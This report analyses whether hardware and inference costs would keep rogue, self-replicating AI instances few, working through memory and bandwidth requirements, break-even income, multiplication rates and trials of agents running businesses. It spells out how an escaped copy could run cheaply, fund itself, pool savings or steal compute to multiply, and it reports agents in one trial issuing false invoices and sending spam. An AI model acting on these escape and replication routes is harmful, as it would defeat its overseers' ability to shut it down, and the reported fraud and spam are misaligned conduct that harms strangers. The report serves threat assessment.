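# Inference hardware cost as a limit on self-sustaining rogue AI instances

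## The hardware-cost objection and its premises

The hardware-cost objection holds that AI models capable enough to survive on their own run only on scarce, expensive machines, so copies outside human control would be few and each would cost a lot to keep running. It answers a worry that AI safety researchers set out in 2023 and have pursued since: that a model could escape human control, earn enough to cover its costs and copy itself until nobody could shut down every copy. People usually offer the objection as reassurance, in a sentence or two, and rarely spell out the steps.

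An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the long list of numbers that training produces. To run the model, a computer must hold the weights in memory and do a great deal of arithmetic for each token, the unit of text (roughly a word or part of one) that a model reads and writes. Engineers call this work inference, and companies usually do it on accelerators, chips such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in datacenters that perform this arithmetic quickly. An ordinary computer virus is a small program that nearly any machine can run unnoticed. By contrast, a copy of a capable AI model is many gigabytes in size and occupies a powerful machine for as long as it works, and that machine costs somebody money every hour.

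### Running, sustaining and multiplying

A rogue instance is a running copy of an AI model that no person or organisation controls. One could arise if a model copied its weights out of its developer's servers, or if a thief stole the weights, started a copy and then lost control of it. Someone could also take an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, give it an open-ended goal and leave it unsupervised. A copy that follows a criminal's instructions is not rogue in this sense, whatever harm it does.

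An instance that merely runs depends on someone else to pay for it. For example, an agent on a rented server that the renter has forgotten about works only until the renter's card expires or the hosting company closes the account. A self-sustaining instance obtains, by its own activity, the computing power it needs to keep running, either by buying it with money it has earned or by taking it without paying. An instance multiplies when it starts copies of itself on other machines. An instance that earns exactly its own rent can sustain itself for years without multiplying. An instance can also multiply without being self-sustaining. If a worm copies a model onto a hundred hijacked machines and the owners reclaim them all the next morning, no copies remain.

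Researchers who test models for self-replication often measure only whether a model can copy itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself (weights, application code and the software environment around them) on other machines without human supervision. This definition does not require the agent to earn money or pay for the machines, so a model could pass such a test while every copy still depended on somebody else's budget. The tasks in *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, also leave out funding. The paper notes that many ways of persisting require an agent to obtain computing power "and, by implication, money to purchase compute", but that simulating access to money and outside suppliers was too complex to include.

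### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The concern in its usual form goes back to Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. Most of them worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and they gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) to a cluster of four. By their definition, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of these things by itself:

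- earn money, for instance by freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The first two are economic, so Kinniment and colleagues had already accounted for a runaway model's need for money to buy GPUs. A critic who objects on grounds of cost has to argue that, at actual market prices, nearly every instance would be unable to earn enough to buy computing power.

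The definition does not require a system to be able to escape from its developer, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted the threshold to cover cases in which someone has already leaked or stolen the weights. They were alarmed by scale, and asked what a system might accomplish with years of running time and "thousands or millions of copies". The copies could spend money to increase their numbers or speed up their own computation, write better software for themselves, and possibly train stronger successors. Even crude crimes such as ransomware and blackmail could do serious damage if enough copies committed them. Much of this danger depends on the number of copies, so a ceiling on that number would matter. But Kinniment and colleagues also had in mind copies that get better at designing bioweapons, and a small population of those would be less reassuring.

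The same researchers tested four simple agents, built from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, on twelve tasks they judged easier than ARA. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. No task required an agent to earn money, and the testers supplied the account when a task called for a cloud server, so the test measured the agents' skill but hardly addressed cost. Later accounts have kept the economic part of the definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), lists making money to fund operations and acquiring new computing resources among the elements of autonomous replication.

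### The objection in four premises

Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. In remarks to The Guardian that appear in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, he warned of a rogue AI able to "copy itself to thousands of computers around the world". The hardware-cost objection is a reason to doubt the word "thousands". Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. A model capable enough to survive on its own needs a large, fast machine.
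2. Such machines are scarce and expensive.
3. A rogue instance must pay for its machine.
4. Its income would rarely cover the cost.

Therefore rogue instances would be few, and each would be expensive to keep running.

Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, briefly raised this objection in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. He said self-replication by a model as strong as Mythos, then Anthropic's most powerful, was "not currently feasible, due to the intense resource requirements involved", and that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm.

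Watkins was commenting on work by Palisade, whose researchers partly agree with him. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had models break into deliberately vulnerable servers and start working copies there. They concede that running the most capable models "may require specialized infrastructure and substantially more hardware", but add that this barrier can shrink, since small open-weight models are improving quickly and a capable system might find cheaper ways to run.

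Hjalmar Wijk, a co-author of the 2023 definition, took a middle position in a 2024 debate on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He thought it might be "quite tough" to shut down every rogue operation, but that "limiting their scale is certainly possible" and it would be surprising if rogue agents could compete with legitimate actors who have many more GPUs (*All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*).

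None of the three sets out the whole argument, and each of its premises can fail independently of the others. Premise 1, that a capable model needs a large and fast machine, is mostly a matter of engineering. This report tests it in "What a machine needs in order to run a capable model", "Consumer graphics cards and unified-memory computers", and "Television boxes and other small devices". The last of these covers the smallest machines and includes the argument by Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, that expensive accelerators "aren't strictly necessary".

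Premise 2 combines a claim about price with a claim about scarcity. A high price stops only buyers, but scarcity also hampers thieves, who need a suitable machine within reach. Air and colleagues accept that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs today. The evidence on price is in "Falling token prices and rising hardware prices", and the section on consumer machines bears on scarcity.

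An agent can also use a company's hosted model instead of running its own. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, points out that such an agent can operate from a consumer laptop with an internet connection, while one that runs its own weights needs the hardware on site. The accelerators still cost money, but the hosting company owns them and recovers their price through per-token charges. The company also keeps control of the model and can close the account, so the agent is not a rogue instance in the strict sense, though it may still cause considerable trouble.

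Premise 3, that the instance must pay for computing power, fails wherever an instance can steal it. "Computing power that is taken and not bought" covers that case. Where premise 3 fails, premise 4 matters much less, because an instance with a stolen machine needs little income.

Premise 4 concerns break-even income, the income at which an instance just covers the cost of its own computing power. The word "rarely" in the premise matters because even a rare success could multiply. Suppose that 99 instances in 100 go broke and the last one earns enough to rent a second machine. If its copies do as well as it did, ten rounds of doubling turn that one survivor into 1,024. Grey and Segerie expect this sort of selection, with copies that make money more efficiently replacing those that do not. The objection therefore requires success to be hard to repeat as well as rare. There is a decent reason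 to think it would be, since each new copy offers the same service to the same customers and pushes down what the others can charge. The section "What an instance must earn to keep running and to multiply" covers these calculations.

### Two objections that resemble it

Sceptics often mention two other obstacles alongside hardware. One is skill. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), splits autonomous replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new machines, and persisting there. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 families of tasks. Models could rent cloud servers, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up deployments that last. In its own post on the tests, AISI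 reported that the models did consistently well on the tasks about obtaining computing power, such as finding their way around a hosting company's website. This shows that a model can order computing power, but the hardware-cost objection is about whether it could afford to.

The other obstacle is detection. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Air and colleagues agree that defenders could in principle spot the transfers. But one replication took 30 to 60 minutes in their trials, and they cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant in which companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

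The detection and cost arguments are easy to confuse because both start from the size of the weights. One of the models in the Palisade trials was about 119 gigabytes, which makes it conspicuous to send and means it needs a machine with enough memory to hold it. But the two arguments apply to different instances. Cost is the only obstacle for an instance that rents a server and pays on time, since it sends no unusual traffic through a company's network. An instance that breaks into servers pays no rent but has to get past their defenders. A model that gets better at breaking in has less need of an income, so progress that answers the skill objection also weakens premise 3.

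### Two meanings of "capable"

Premise 1 refers to a model "capable enough to survive", which could mean either fixed or relative capability. Fixed capability is a set level of skill, such as what the best model of 2026 can do. Relative capability is skill compared with the best models that others are running at the same time. A program that translated as well as today's free tools would have earned a fortune in 1990 but would earn next to nothing now, because its relative capability has fallen sharply while its fixed capability is unchanged.

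Some of a rogue instance's tasks require a fixed level of capability. Copying a file to a new server and starting an inference program there does not get harder when others have better models. Earning money does, because clients choose whoever does the best work for the price, and a rogue instance with a small model would be competing against firms that run much larger ones. Legitimate firms stay out of some markets, such as fraud, but human criminals with good models do not. Breaking into computers is an intermediate case, since neglected machines stay as vulnerable as they were, while well-run ones become harder to attack as their owners get better tools.

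How long the objection holds depends on which reading is correct. If survival takes only a fixed level of skill, premise 1 weakens each time developers fit that skill into a smaller model. Two of the models that produced working copies in the Palisade trials ran on a single accelerator, which Air and colleagues price at $1 to $2 an hour in the cloud. Watkins's remark about Mythos and the concession by Air and colleagues do not change this, because both concern the strongest models and neither shows that an instance must be that strong to survive. If survival depends on capability relative to other models, premise 1 can stay true for as long as the best models need large machines. But the sceptic must then explain why a rogue instance has to keep up with the best models. The obvious reasons are that it competes with them for customers and that defenders use them too.

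So on either reading, the objection depends heavily on premise 4, which concerns income, at least for instances that cover their own costs. The two readings differ most over time, so the choice between them matters most in "The objection in 2030".

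## What a machine needs in order to run a capable model

Premise 1 is that a capable model needs a large, fast machine, and both requirements depend on memory. The machine needs enough memory to hold the model, and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read that memory, limits how fast the model generates text. Getting enough memory is usually harder than getting enough bandwidth.

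### Fitting the model into memory

The space that a model's weights take up is a simple product:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model's weights are numbers called parameters, and developers commonly store each one in 16 bits (2 bytes). Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, such as 8 (1 byte) or 4 (half a byte). A model of 27 billion parameters therefore takes 54 GB at 16 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. One trillion parameters at 4 bits take 500 GB, and five trillion at 8 bits take 5 TB.

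The machine also needs memory for the text the model is working on. For every token it has read or written, the model stores intermediate results in the KV (key-value) cache, so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text to produce each new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a study of how many tokens the world's chips could produce, puts the cache at about 280 MB for 8,000 tokens, or 35 KB per token, in Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. At that rate, the 25,000 tokens that Epoch AI takes as typical for a coding agent would need about 0.9 GB, and 128,000 tokens about 4.5 GB. K2.6 compresses its cache heavily, and many other models need much more. The cache is small next to 500 GB of weights, but a 16 GB graphics card holding a 13.5 GB model has only 2.5 GB left for it.

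Memory is also the biggest difference between datacenter and consumer chips. Nvidia's H100 datacenter accelerator and its RTX 5080 gaming card perform a similar number of operations per second at 32-bit precision, but the H100 has five times the memory and more than three times the memory bandwidth.

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Largest model it could hold at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 (gaming card) | 16 GB | about 1,000 GB/s | 32 billion parameters |
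| RTX 5090 (top gaming card) | 32 GB | about 1,800 GB/s | 64 billion |
| H100 (datacenter) | 80 GB | about 3,300 GB/s | 160 billion |
| One chip of a GB200 rack (datacenter) | 186 GB | 8,000 GB/s | about 370 billion |
| One chip of a GB300 rack (datacenter) | 288 GB | 8,000 GB/s | about 575 billion |

The figures in the last column leave no room for a cache, so the practical limits are lower. No single chip in the table can hold a trillion-parameter model, so running one requires several chips with fast links between them. Nvidia sells these chips in servers of eight or racks of 72. A GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of memory in total, and a GB300 rack has 20.7 TB.

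### What quantisation costs in quality

Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits rarely makes a difference that tests can detect. Rounding to 4 bits after training usually reduces accuracy slightly, and below 4 bits the losses grow quickly. Developers can avoid much of the loss by rounding during training, so that the model learns to work with coarse weights. Moonshot, publishing as Kimi (2026), reports doing this for its largest model, Kimi K3, from the first stage of post-training. In Kimi's own tests in July 2026, K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Four bits per weight are evidently compatible with performance near the frontier, although outsiders can't measure how much accuracy K3 lost because there is no higher-precision version to compare it with.

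According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, K3's configuration leaves several parts unquantised, including the attention layers and the output layer. Its 2.8 trillion parameters therefore take somewhat more space than the 1.4 TB the formula gives.

Quantisation offers only a one-time saving on hardware. Reducing a 27-billion-parameter model from 16 bits to 4 shrinks it from 54 GB to 13.5 GB, so it can run on a gaming card instead of a datacenter chip. K3 has already been quantised this way. At 2 bits it would lose much of its quality and still take up 700 GB.

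### Why memory bandwidth caps the speed of one copy

To produce a token, the processor has to read every weight that the token uses. The fast memory on the processor itself is tiny (about 50 MB on an H100), so the chip fetches the weights from main memory again for each new token. This sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A 13.5 GB model can generate at most 74 tokens per second on a gaming card that reads memory at 1,000 GB per second. The limit is about 18 tokens per second on a desktop computer that reads memory at 250 GB per second, a typical speed for machines with unified memory (one pool shared by the processor and the graphics chip).

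According to Erdil (2025), *Inference economics of language models*, the time per token is generally the longer of the time to read the weights and the time to do the arithmetic. Each parameter needs about two operations per token, so a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 billion. A chip that performs 50 trillion operations a second finishes them in about a millisecond, but reading the weights at 1,000 GB per second takes 13.5 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 90% of the time. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026), a paper on vocabulary size, also reports that memory is the bottleneck in the last step of the computation when a device serves one user, with the chip reading the weights at close to its peak bandwidth.

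Speculative decoding can partly overcome this ceiling by having a small draft model guess the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in a single pass over its weights. Epoch AI estimates that the best implementations triple output. But other factors reduce real speeds, and when Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 recorded runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia hardware, the machines appeared to achieve only about 30% of their rated bandwidth. That figure includes the time chips spend exchanging data, so a model on a single chip should do better.

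Eighteen tokens a second is slow for a human user, and Epoch AI treats 35 tokens a second as roughly the minimum that users find acceptable. Speed matters less to a rogue instance that works through the night. At 18 tokens a second, it would write about 1.6 million tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that employees at Meta, who are heavy users of AI, each consume around 1 million output tokens a day. A desktop computer could therefore match the volume of text, if not the quality, that such an employee gets from a datacenter.

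When reading a prompt, the machine processes the tokens in parallel, so one pass over the weights covers them all and arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck. At 50 trillion operations per second, a 27-billion-parameter model would need at least 27 seconds to read a fresh prompt of 25,000 tokens. Agents read far more than they write, so a computer with a weak graphics chip may spend most of its time on this stage, though the cache keeps it from processing the same text twice.

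Adding chips raises the maximum speed, because each chip reads only its share of the weights. But the chips must then exchange partial results several times in every layer of the model, and faster memory doesn't shorten these exchanges. Erdil's formula adds the reading time and the exchange time. As the number of chips grows, reading takes less time and exchanges take more, so beyond some number, adding chips makes the model slower. For Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, Erdil estimates a maximum of 234 tokens per second on 26 H100s, assuming a delay of about a microsecond between neighbouring chips. The delay between computers on the ordinary internet is many thousands of times longer, which is the main difficulty in splitting a model across many small devices.

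### Models that store much and read little

A trillion-parameter model that read all its weights for every token would be too slow to be practical. With 4-bit weights and 1,000 GB per second of memory bandwidth, it could write at most two tokens a second. Nearly all the large open-weight models of 2026 avoid this with a design called mixture of experts. It divides most of each layer into many blocks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. The machine has to store every expert but reads only the ones the router picks.

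*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier model in K2.6's family, gives one trillion total parameters, with 32 billion active for each token. K3 has 896 experts per layer and uses 16 at a time, so 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the French company's model has a similar design, with 49 billion of its one trillion parameters active. The figures for two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, come from a programmer's blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026).

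| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Memory at 4 bits | Read per token at 4 bits | Ceiling at 1,000 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | about 40 billion | 377 GB | 20 GB | 50 tokens/s |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 500 GB | 16 GB | 62 tokens/s |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 500 GB | 25 GB | 41 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 800 GB | 25 GB | 41 tokens/s |
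| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | 52 GB | 19 tokens/s |

The last three columns are calculated from the first two and assume that every weight is stored at 4 bits. The ceiling also assumes that the whole model fits in memory of that speed, which is not true of any gaming card. Even so, the table changes what premise 1 implies. Running a single copy of K2 requires reading barely more data per token than running a dense 27-billion-parameter model. The machine needs a very large memory, but that memory can be fairly slow, which makes it much cheaper. If hardware is to keep rogue instances scarce, computers with a lot of ordinary memory therefore matter as well as datacenter accelerators.

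The storage cannot be arbitrarily slow. If most of K2 sits on a solid-state drive that delivers 10 GB per second, the model would take about 1.6 seconds per token and write about 54,000 tokens a day. That might be enough for an instance that only needs to keep running and send an occasional email, but it would hardly be enough for one that has to earn money.

### Why a lone copy pays more per token

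When a machine reads the weights to produce a token for one user, it can use them for other users' tokens before discarding them, which is called batching. Reading the weights takes as long for one conversation as for fifty, so the cost per token falls as the batch grows, until the arithmetic units are fully occupied.

On an H100, memory bandwidth limits the 13.5 GB model to at most 244 tokens per second for a single conversation. The arithmetic units, which perform nearly 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, could produce about 18,000. At a rent of $2 an hour, the figure Erdil uses, generating a million tokens costs about $2.30 with a single conversation and about 3 cents with a full batch. Both figures assume perfect efficiency, so the ratio, roughly 75 to 1, is more an upper bound than a forecast.

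The gap can be even wider for large models on large machines. Epoch AI modelled K2.6 on a GB200 rack and found that output rises until the rack serves about 870 users at once. After correcting for real-world losses, it expects the rack to produce about 400,000 tokens per second. One correction adds a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds to every step, regardless of the number of users. That delay would limit a lone copy on the same rack to 200 steps per second, or perhaps 600 tokens per second with speculative decoding, so each token would cost it several hundred times what the provider pays.

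An instance running a single copy of itself would look for the smallest machine that holds the model rather than rent a whole rack. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, just enough for K2.6. On Epoch AI's corrected figures, a lone copy would take about 7 milliseconds per token on that machine, 2 to read 16 GB of active weights and 5 for the fixed delay. At $2 per chip-hour, that is around $30 per million tokens. Moonshot sells K2.6's output at $4 per million, which Epoch AI guesses is close to cost. The lone copy's tokens would therefore cost seven or eight times as much as Moonshot's, which is a commercial disadvantage but far smaller than several hundred to one.

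The gap is modest partly because the mixture-of-experts design helps a lone copy more than it helps a provider. Erdil gives a formula for how much of the model a batch has to read, assuming the router picks experts at random. In a model like K3, which uses one expert in 56, a single conversation reads under 2% of the experts per token. A batch of 56 conversations reads about 64% of them, and a batch of 200 about 97%. A provider therefore has to read nearly all the experts at each step and needs a big batch to spread that reading over many conversations, while a lone copy avoids most of it.

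A rogue instance with several jobs can also fill a batch by itself, by running them side by side on one set of weights. On a single H100, the weights of the 27-billion-parameter model leave 66 GB free. If the model's cache were as compact as K2.6's, that would fit about 75 agents, each with 25,000 tokens of text. The chip would have to read all their caches as well as the weights at every step, so the gain would be smaller than the 75 to 1 above. Running at around 40 tokens per second each, the agents could still write about 3,100 tokens per second together, nearly 14 times what one agent could. In practice the numbers would be lower, since many small models have bulkier caches and no chip reaches its rated speed.

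Any estimate of how many rogue instances there could be should therefore count agents rather than accelerators. With models of this size, a hundred rented accelerators could run several thousand agents. Running a single copy is inefficient because it has too little work to fill the hardware. Whether a rogue instance could find 75 worthwhile jobs to do at once depends on the market for its work, not on its hardware.

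Long texts also weaken the provider's advantage. Epoch AI's rack is most efficient at about 870 users when each sends 8,000 tokens, but at about 130 when each sends 25,000. Agents, including rogue ones, tend to work with long texts.

### How large the strongest models are

Open-weight models require little guesswork. Moonshot released K3's weights in late July 2026. It was then the largest open-weight model, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), and ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Xinhua also reports that Alibaba had promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 at the end of October, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) relays a report that DeepSeek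 was training a two-trillion-parameter model in September and planned to go on to eight trillion.

These models are far larger than their predecessors. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, published at the end of 2024, listed Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B as the best open-weight models. They have 123 billion and 70 billion parameters, and at 4 bits either fits on one H100. K3 needs more than 1.4 TB of memory. In less than two years, the hardware needed to run the best open-weight model grew from a single accelerator to a server full of them. This strengthens premise 1 if "capable" is relative, but not if it means a fixed level of ability.

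The companies that make the strongest closed models do not publish their sizes, and estimates differ widely. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates size from recall of obscure facts, on the theory that a model has to store these but can reason its way to many other answers. Li put 1,400 factual questions to models of known size, fitted a line relating score to size, and used it to estimate the sizes of closed models. This gave about 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and about 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. Benjamin and Lawrence reran his code and found that it raised negative scores to zero, contrary to what the paper states. This increased the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often, and so exaggerated the size that a high score implied. They also judged 131 of the questions ambiguous or wrongly marked. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for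 GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters and gave about 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. Benjamin and Lawrence have little confidence in their own estimates either, and take the sixfold drop for GPT-5.5 as a sign that the method is fragile.

Prices offer a rough check on model size. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot makes almost none, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to serve. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than K2.6, which has one trillion parameters. That fits a size of a few trillion better than either end of the range. For newer models there are only rumours, such as the ten trillion parameters that 新智元's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* attributes to GPT-6 Astra.

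A single copy of Kimi's K3, the best open-weight model of July 2026, needs one server, though a very expensive one. Kimi's model card, as hosted for Dell's customers, lists K3 as compatible with a Dell server that holds eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Together the chips have about 2.3 TB of memory, which is enough for the weights and some long texts. Kimi recommends serving K3 on linked systems of 64 or more accelerators, but that recommendation is for companies that want to serve many customers efficiently.

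A stolen copy of a closed model could need anything from one server to most of a rack. At 1.1 trillion parameters and 4 bits, the weights would take 550 GB, which fits on eight H100s. At the rumoured ten trillion parameters and 8 bits, they would take 10 TB, which would need most of a GB200 rack. Epoch AI counts about 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025, and their owners keep them busy. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. A rogue instance would be competing for machines that paying customers already queue to use. Premise 1 is plainly true for models of this size, but a 27-billion-parameter model needs only a single graphics card.

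## What an instance must earn to keep running and to multiply

Premise 4 is that a rogue instance would rarely earn enough to pay for its computing power. An instance running on a desktop computer needs a few dollars a day, while a trillion-parameter model on rented accelerators needs several hundred.

### Break-even income

An instance on a rented machine breaks even when its income equals its rent:

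break-even income per day (rented) = hourly rent × 24

In the AI newsletter *Import AI 467*, Clark quotes an August 2026 calculation by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that $250,000 a year is 15 times the spot rate for an H100. That works out at about $16,700 a year, or $1.90 an hour, so an instance on one H100 must earn about $46 a day to break even. The eight H100s that can hold Kimi K2.6 would cost about $365 a day, or $133,000 a year.

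An owned machine uses electricity every day and eventually wears out, so its purchase price counts as well, spread over its life:

break-even income per day (owned) = purchase price ÷ life in days + electricity per day

For example, a $4,000 computer that draws 0.4 kW uses 9.6 kWh a day, which costs $1.44 at 15 cents per kWh. If the computer lasts four years, its purchase price adds $2.74 a day, so an instance must earn $4.18 a day to break even. An instance that earned only $2 a day could pay for its power but could not save enough for a replacement, so it would stop when the hardware failed.

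*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI systems that fund themselves, lists five costs that expected revenue has to cover: inference, outside tools, cloud servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Failed attempts can easily be the largest cost. An agent that completes 40% of the jobs it tries pays for an average of two and a half attempts per paid job, and one that completes 2.5% pays for forty.

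Sharing a machine lowers the amount each agent must earn. If one H100 can run about 75 agents on a 27-billion-parameter model, each agent has to bring in 61 cents a day.

### Earning enough to multiply

To multiply, an instance needs a surplus large enough to pay for the next machine:

days to fund the next machine = price of the next machine ÷ (daily income − daily running cost)

If the instance on the $4,000 computer earns $10 a day, it has $8.56 left after electricity and can buy a second computer after about 467 days. Over four years it would save about $12,500, enough for three computers, one of which would replace the original. It would have to earn at least $6.92 a day to leave two working computers when the first wears out.

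Growth at this rate is slow. If every copy earned $10 a day and saved on its own, the population would double every 467 days and take nearly 13 years to pass a thousand, even if no computer ever broke. Copies that pooled their savings would pass a thousand in a little under ten years. Pooling is plausible. Qu and colleagues describe agents that share one cryptocurrency wallet, and *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports simulations in which agents that needed energy to keep operating temporarily supported one another without being told to.

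With a rented H100, the instance that earns $10 a day loses $36 a day and soon stops running. A successful instance can multiply without buying hardware. It needs only enough cash to pay a new copy's rent until that copy finds its own customers. If that takes a month, as assumed in the table, each new copy requires about $1,370.

| Daily income | Days to fund another $4,000 computer | Days to fund another rented H100 |
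|---|---|---|
| $10 | 467 | never |
| $20 | 216 | never |
| $40 | 104 | never |
| $80 | 51 | 40 |
| $160 | 25 | 12 |

These figures are illustrative, and the same income is easier to earn on the H100, which does far more work. Still, renting makes it harder for an instance to survive but lets it multiply faster. If an instance and all its copies each earned $80 a day on a rented H100, they would pass a thousand copies in about 13 months.

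All this assumes that nobody interferes. Qu and colleagues add the condition that new copies must start faster than people shut existing ones down. For the computer earning $10 a day, the average copy must therefore survive 467 days. For the rented H100 at $80 a day, it must survive only 40, so a hosting company that found and closed such accounts within two weeks would shrink the population, but one that took three months would not.

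### Income from work that someone supplies

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) is the most direct measure of whether AI agents can do work that people pay for. It contains 240 freelance projects, including 3D models, floor plans, animations and data analysis, each with its original brief and the work that a professional delivered. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version instead. The professionals' work cost an average of $632.60 per project, with a median of $200.

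In October 2025 the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026, reports 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The expected income per attempt, which is the success rate times the average price, rose from $16 to $100 and then to $261. The Center for AI Safety let agents spend up to $50 per project, and up to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. An agent that spent $150 every time would have lost about $50 per project at Fable 5's success rate, but would make about $110 at Fable 5.2's. The best agents therefore probably became profitable at this kind of work during 2026, provided that someone gave them the projects.

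That estimate assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. The Center for AI Safety's data offer some support for this, since success rates stayed level or rose slightly on projects that had taken a human longer. But on a project at the median price of $200, even Fable 5.2's expected earnings would be only $83, less than the spending cap.

Fable 5.2 is a closed model, so a rogue instance could run it only if the weights had left Anthropic. If a stolen copy fitted on eight H100s, it would need about seven attempts every five days to cover the rent. The index allows up to 24 hours per project, so the pace is feasible, but finding seven clients every five days may not be. The 358 freelancers who supplied most of the projects had verified Upwork accounts with an average of 89 earlier jobs each, and a new account has no such record. Mazeika and colleagues also left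 out projects that required dealing with people during the work.

The freelancers had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork over 2,341 hours, or about $10 an hour, more than five times the hourly rent of an H100. An instance that could win and complete the same work around the clock would easily earn enough to multiply.

Some tests produce even more striking figures because they supply the pay as well as the work. In ClawWork, agents buy their tokens with simulated wages that no client pays. According to Artificial Intelligence Newswire, the best models earned a simulated $10,000 in seven hours.

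### Income from work that the agent has to find

Agents that have to find their own customers have done far worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent took over a small iPhone app and had $350 in cash, a computer and 24 hours to grow the business. It gained five users and no revenue. Its cash fell by about $100, but Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, presumably because that figure includes the cost of tokens.

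Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a larger trial, in which seven leading models each got $300, a Mac mini and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. Together they spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on inference. The inference cost $133 per agent per day, enough to rent almost three H100s. Several models behaved badly. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 of work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 harvested about 780 email addresses of job seekers and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once, so it is unknown whether any recipients would have paid.

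In December 2026 the research company Andon Labs published a test with newer models and stricter rules. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account and a way to take card payments. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but made no sales.

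The 23 real businesses run by leading models made no profit. This is decent evidence that agents in late 2026 can't support themselves within three days, but few human founders could either. A rogue instance that could already pay for a few months of hardware rental would have much longer to find customers. Andon Labs also banned unsolicited outreach, which a rogue instance might use.

Longer-running agents that pay their own bills exist, although the evidence on them is mostly anecdotal. The seller of *build or die*, a service that gives an agent a computer and a wallet and lets it run until the money is gone, reported that 13 of 23 agents had stopped running. One spent $11 a day on Claude Sonnet and ran for less than a week. In September 2026, agents were emailing people to ask for freelance work to pay for their tokens. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026)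 describes hiring one. The $8 would pay for about four hours on an H100, or five and a half days of electricity for the $4,000 computer.

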